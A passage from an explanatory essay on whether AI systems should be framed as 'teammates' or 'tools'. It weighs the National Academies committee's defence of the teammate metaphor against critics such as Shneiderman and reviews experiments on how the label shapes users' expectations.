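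The mistake probably came from shorthand, since researchers in this field often call a hidden person "the agent". But it affected the recommendations. In one of the 57 objectives, the committee proposes research on AI as a coordinator or "human resource manager" for teams, and justifies it by citing "some success in situations in which AI guided coordination of the team". Apart from the drone work, its evidence is a set of mock resuscitation exercises in which coaching helped, and the committee doesn't say that a machine did the coaching.

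The idea may still be good. The later experiment in which GPT-5 helped groups choose a job candidate is better evidence for it than anything the committee cited, although GPT-5 guided a discussion rather than the timing of a crew's work.

### The case against "teammate"

The disagreement about how computers should relate to people is much older than the drone simulator. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces it to two early visions of computing. J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 about a symbiosis in which the computer would be something like a colleague, while Douglas Engelbart wrote in 1962 about augmenting human intellect with computers that people controlled.

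Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is the best-known critic of the team metaphor. As the National Academies committee summarises his argument, a perfect teammate sounds appealing, but designers may be unable to deliver one, leaving users "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertool", "tele-bot" and "active appliance", which make clear that the system serves people's goals and people stay in control. A photographer who thinks of the synthetic pilot as a teammate may assume it will notice that she has gone quiet, which she wouldn't expect of an appliance.

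Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that machines lack things that make someone a teammate, including needs of their own. A program therefore can't give something up for the crew, as a navigator does when he stops planning the route to help the photographer. Others have added that a machine can't be vulnerable and so can't take part in mutual trust. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argues in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?* that people have to consider a human partner's feelings, but with AI only the answers matter, so he would call it a powerful tool. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent* rejects the word "agent" as well.

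A third objection is that the teammate metaphor encourages designers to imitate people and so waste what machines are good at. The ACT-R pilot, which reads slowly and goes through the alphabet, is an almost exaggerated example. Imitating these human limits made sense in a training partner, but a designer who only wanted photographs of targets would have had no reason to do so.

### The committee's replies

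The committee accepted that these arguments had merit but "strongly" preferred to keep the metaphor. Its main reply was that interdependence defines a team. A person and an AI system can meet this definition by having different roles, depending on each other and doing something together that neither could do alone. Calling them a team directs attention to communication, mutual support and backup, which matter more as systems become more capable.

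Quandt (2023), in *'Human-AI Teaming' – Review of the National Academies of Science Report*, objects that the committee never defines interdependence or explains what a team needs beyond ordinary human-AI interaction. He gives the example of a person who sits at a station and follows instructions, unaware of contributing to any shared goal. This person has a role that others depend on, but it would be strange to call this person a team member.

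That is a good objection, but Quandt's own requirement seems too strong. He thinks an AI team member must be aware of its task, aware that its teammate is aware of the teammate's own task, aware that the teammate is aware of this, and so on without end. A dog certainly doesn't meet this standard, and three students in a drone simulator probably don't either.

The committee's second reply was that it saw no reason to restrict teams to humans, because the military has long worked with dogs, birds and sea mammals. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, search dogs and uncrewed aircraft worked alongside soldiers and police, and the dogs did not need to search the way a person would.

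The comparison with dogs is a good answer to the claim that teammates must be human. It is a weaker answer to Groom and Nass, since a dog has needs and can form a bond with its handler. It doesn't answer Shneiderman at all, because he worries about what people will expect. People have long lived with dogs and don't expect them to read maps, but an AI system that writes fluent English gives a much more misleading impression of what it understands.

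The committee's third reply was that "teammate" doesn't mean equal or human-like. Members of a team can differ in authority, ability and responsibility, and the committee thought it misleading to give AI human-like features that encourage people to see it as human. It also agreed that AI should do what it does best, except when it stands in for a person in training, as the synthetic pilot does.

Others define "teammate" differently from the committee. Wynne and Lyons, whose work the committee cites, describe a machine as teammate-like to the extent that people see it as altruistic, benevolent and emotive, among other things. ARLIS, a research centre at the University of Maryland, uses the word "team" much more loosely. For example, ARLIS (2021) counts disaster planners and an AI system that appears as a dashboard and decision support tool as a team of humans and AI. Under the committee's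 standard, which requires some autonomy as well as interdependence, the dashboard is probably a tool, like a map, rather than a teammate.

The committee argues that designing AI as a teammate makes it more human-centred, and supports this with three decades of research on teamwork. But most of that research is about human teams, and the first of the seven gaps the committee identifies is that nobody knows whether models of human teams apply to AI.

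### Design or words?

Much of the dispute is about wording, because Shneiderman and the committee both want people in control and AI that helps without pretending to be human. They are also partly discussing different things. The committee defended "teammate" as a goal, conceding that the AI of its time fell well short of being a good one, while Shneiderman was asking how users would interpret the word now.

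Other supporters of treating AI as a partner or teammate also want human oversight. Karen Panetta of Tufts University, who takes the opposite side from Etzioni in Communications of the ACM, thinks it "essential" for people to partner with AI, but she also wouldn't let AI make decisions without humans in the loop. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes that people should relate to AI systems as handlers do to their charges, taking responsibility for the systems' mistakes and having a say in how they are retrained. Shneiderman could accept most of that. Yet the paper concludes that people must treat AI as a teammate, because using something so opaque and unpredictable as if it were a hammer is risky, or even negligent.

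So each side thinks the other's word will make people careless. This is a factual question, and experiments could answer it.

Some differences between a teammate and a tool do affect design. The committee wanted long-lived teams to have overlapping roles so that members can take over from one another. A designer of supertools would have little reason to build a drone pilot that starts planning the route when the navigator falls behind. A teammate may also reasonably decline a waypoint that leads past an armed ship, while an appliance would presumably display a warning and proceed. The distinction makes little difference to whether a system should volunteer information, because the photographer would learn the same thing from a "teammate" that writes "Climbing to 3,200" as from a "supertool" that flashes the altitude display.

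*Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, raises both questions. Its title is about what people should build, and its abstract is about whether they should view an AI system as a tool or a teammate. The answers could differ, since a designer might build an agent that takes the initiative and backs people up, and still call it a tool.

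*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes changing the metaphor to "sidekick", meaning a system that does some work itself and helps a person do the rest. The paper reports applying the idea to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and claims that it led to design ideas that other approaches couldn't have produced. That would be hard to establish without giving the same problems to designers using a different metaphor. "Sidekick" is also one of the words Shneiderman specifically warned against.

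Google's experience suggests that the word influences what people build. The designers told their agent to be friendly and sociable, partly so that users would treat it as a teammate and not just a tool. This is close to what the committee advised against and supports the critics' view that designers won't keep to the committee's careful definition.

It also didn't settle what users should expect. Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams and found that each was working out separately what the agent was and how to behave toward it. They tended to think it should earn its independence gradually. Seventeen interviews at one company can't show how common these reactions are, but the agent had joined real teams with a history, which hardly any of the laboratory experiments can offer.

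The loose use of "teammate" also causes problems for research. Qadri and colleagues cite a review by Hughes and Habli, who found that nearly half of 53 experiments on human-AI teams examined something more like an assistant. In those experiments, one person and one AI system took turns, with the person giving orders and the AI carrying them out. Findings about "AI teammates" from such experiments may not apply to a drone crew.

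### What the label does to users

Alexandra Harris-Watson, a psychologist at Purdue University, says in the university's *Teammate or tool?* that the word "teammate" could backfire at work because people may resist it or feel that their organisation is devaluing them.

She and two colleagues tested the label on 505 students, who read about an AI system joining their team. The description called the system a "tool" for half of the students and a "teammate" for the other half. Those who read "teammate" thought the AI had more agency, meaning the ability to plan and pursue goals, and more capacity for feelings. This supports the first step of Shneiderman's argument, since changing one word changed what the students believed about a system they had never used.

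The "teammate" label lowered students' ratings of the AI by a net 0.17 points or so for usefulness and 0.33 for ease of interaction, leaving out any effect that came from attributing feelings to the AI. Students who attributed more agency to the AI also rated it as more useful, which gave the label an indirect benefit of about 0.10 points on the usefulness scale. Apart from this, the label lowered the usefulness rating by 0.27. For ease of interaction, the corresponding figures were a gain of 0.09 and a loss of 0.42.

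The researchers emphasise one reading of the results, that the label can help by making people see a mind in the machine, but the harm was larger than the help. The separate estimates of help and harm are less certain than the overall effect, because the experiment assigned the label at random but not the beliefs about agency. The students also never used the AI, so they had no opportunity to be disappointed by it.

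In a separate survey of 751 employees who used AI at work, those who already saw it as a teammate tended to think it had more of a mind, and those who thought so tended to find it more useful. This doesn't contradict the experiment. People may start to see a system as a teammate because it has worked well for them, and an organisation can't create that experience by calling the software a teammate.

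In a study from the Navy's submarine medical laboratory that bears on carelessness, Guillory, Nastasi and colleagues (2026) found that people thought they had been more accurate when the technology helping them had the role of "tool" rather than "teammate". They may have taken credit for the tool's work, which would be a reason to worry about "tool", Shneiderman's preferred word, or they may really have been more accurate. The first explanation holds only if their perceived accuracy differed from their actual accuracy, and the abstract reports only the former.

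A better test would give two groups of crews the same synthetic pilot, each under one of the two names, ask them what they expect it to do, and then have them fly several missions with it. The experimenters could then compare the two groups on the committee's over-promise rate. If Shneiderman is right, the rate will be higher for the "teammate".
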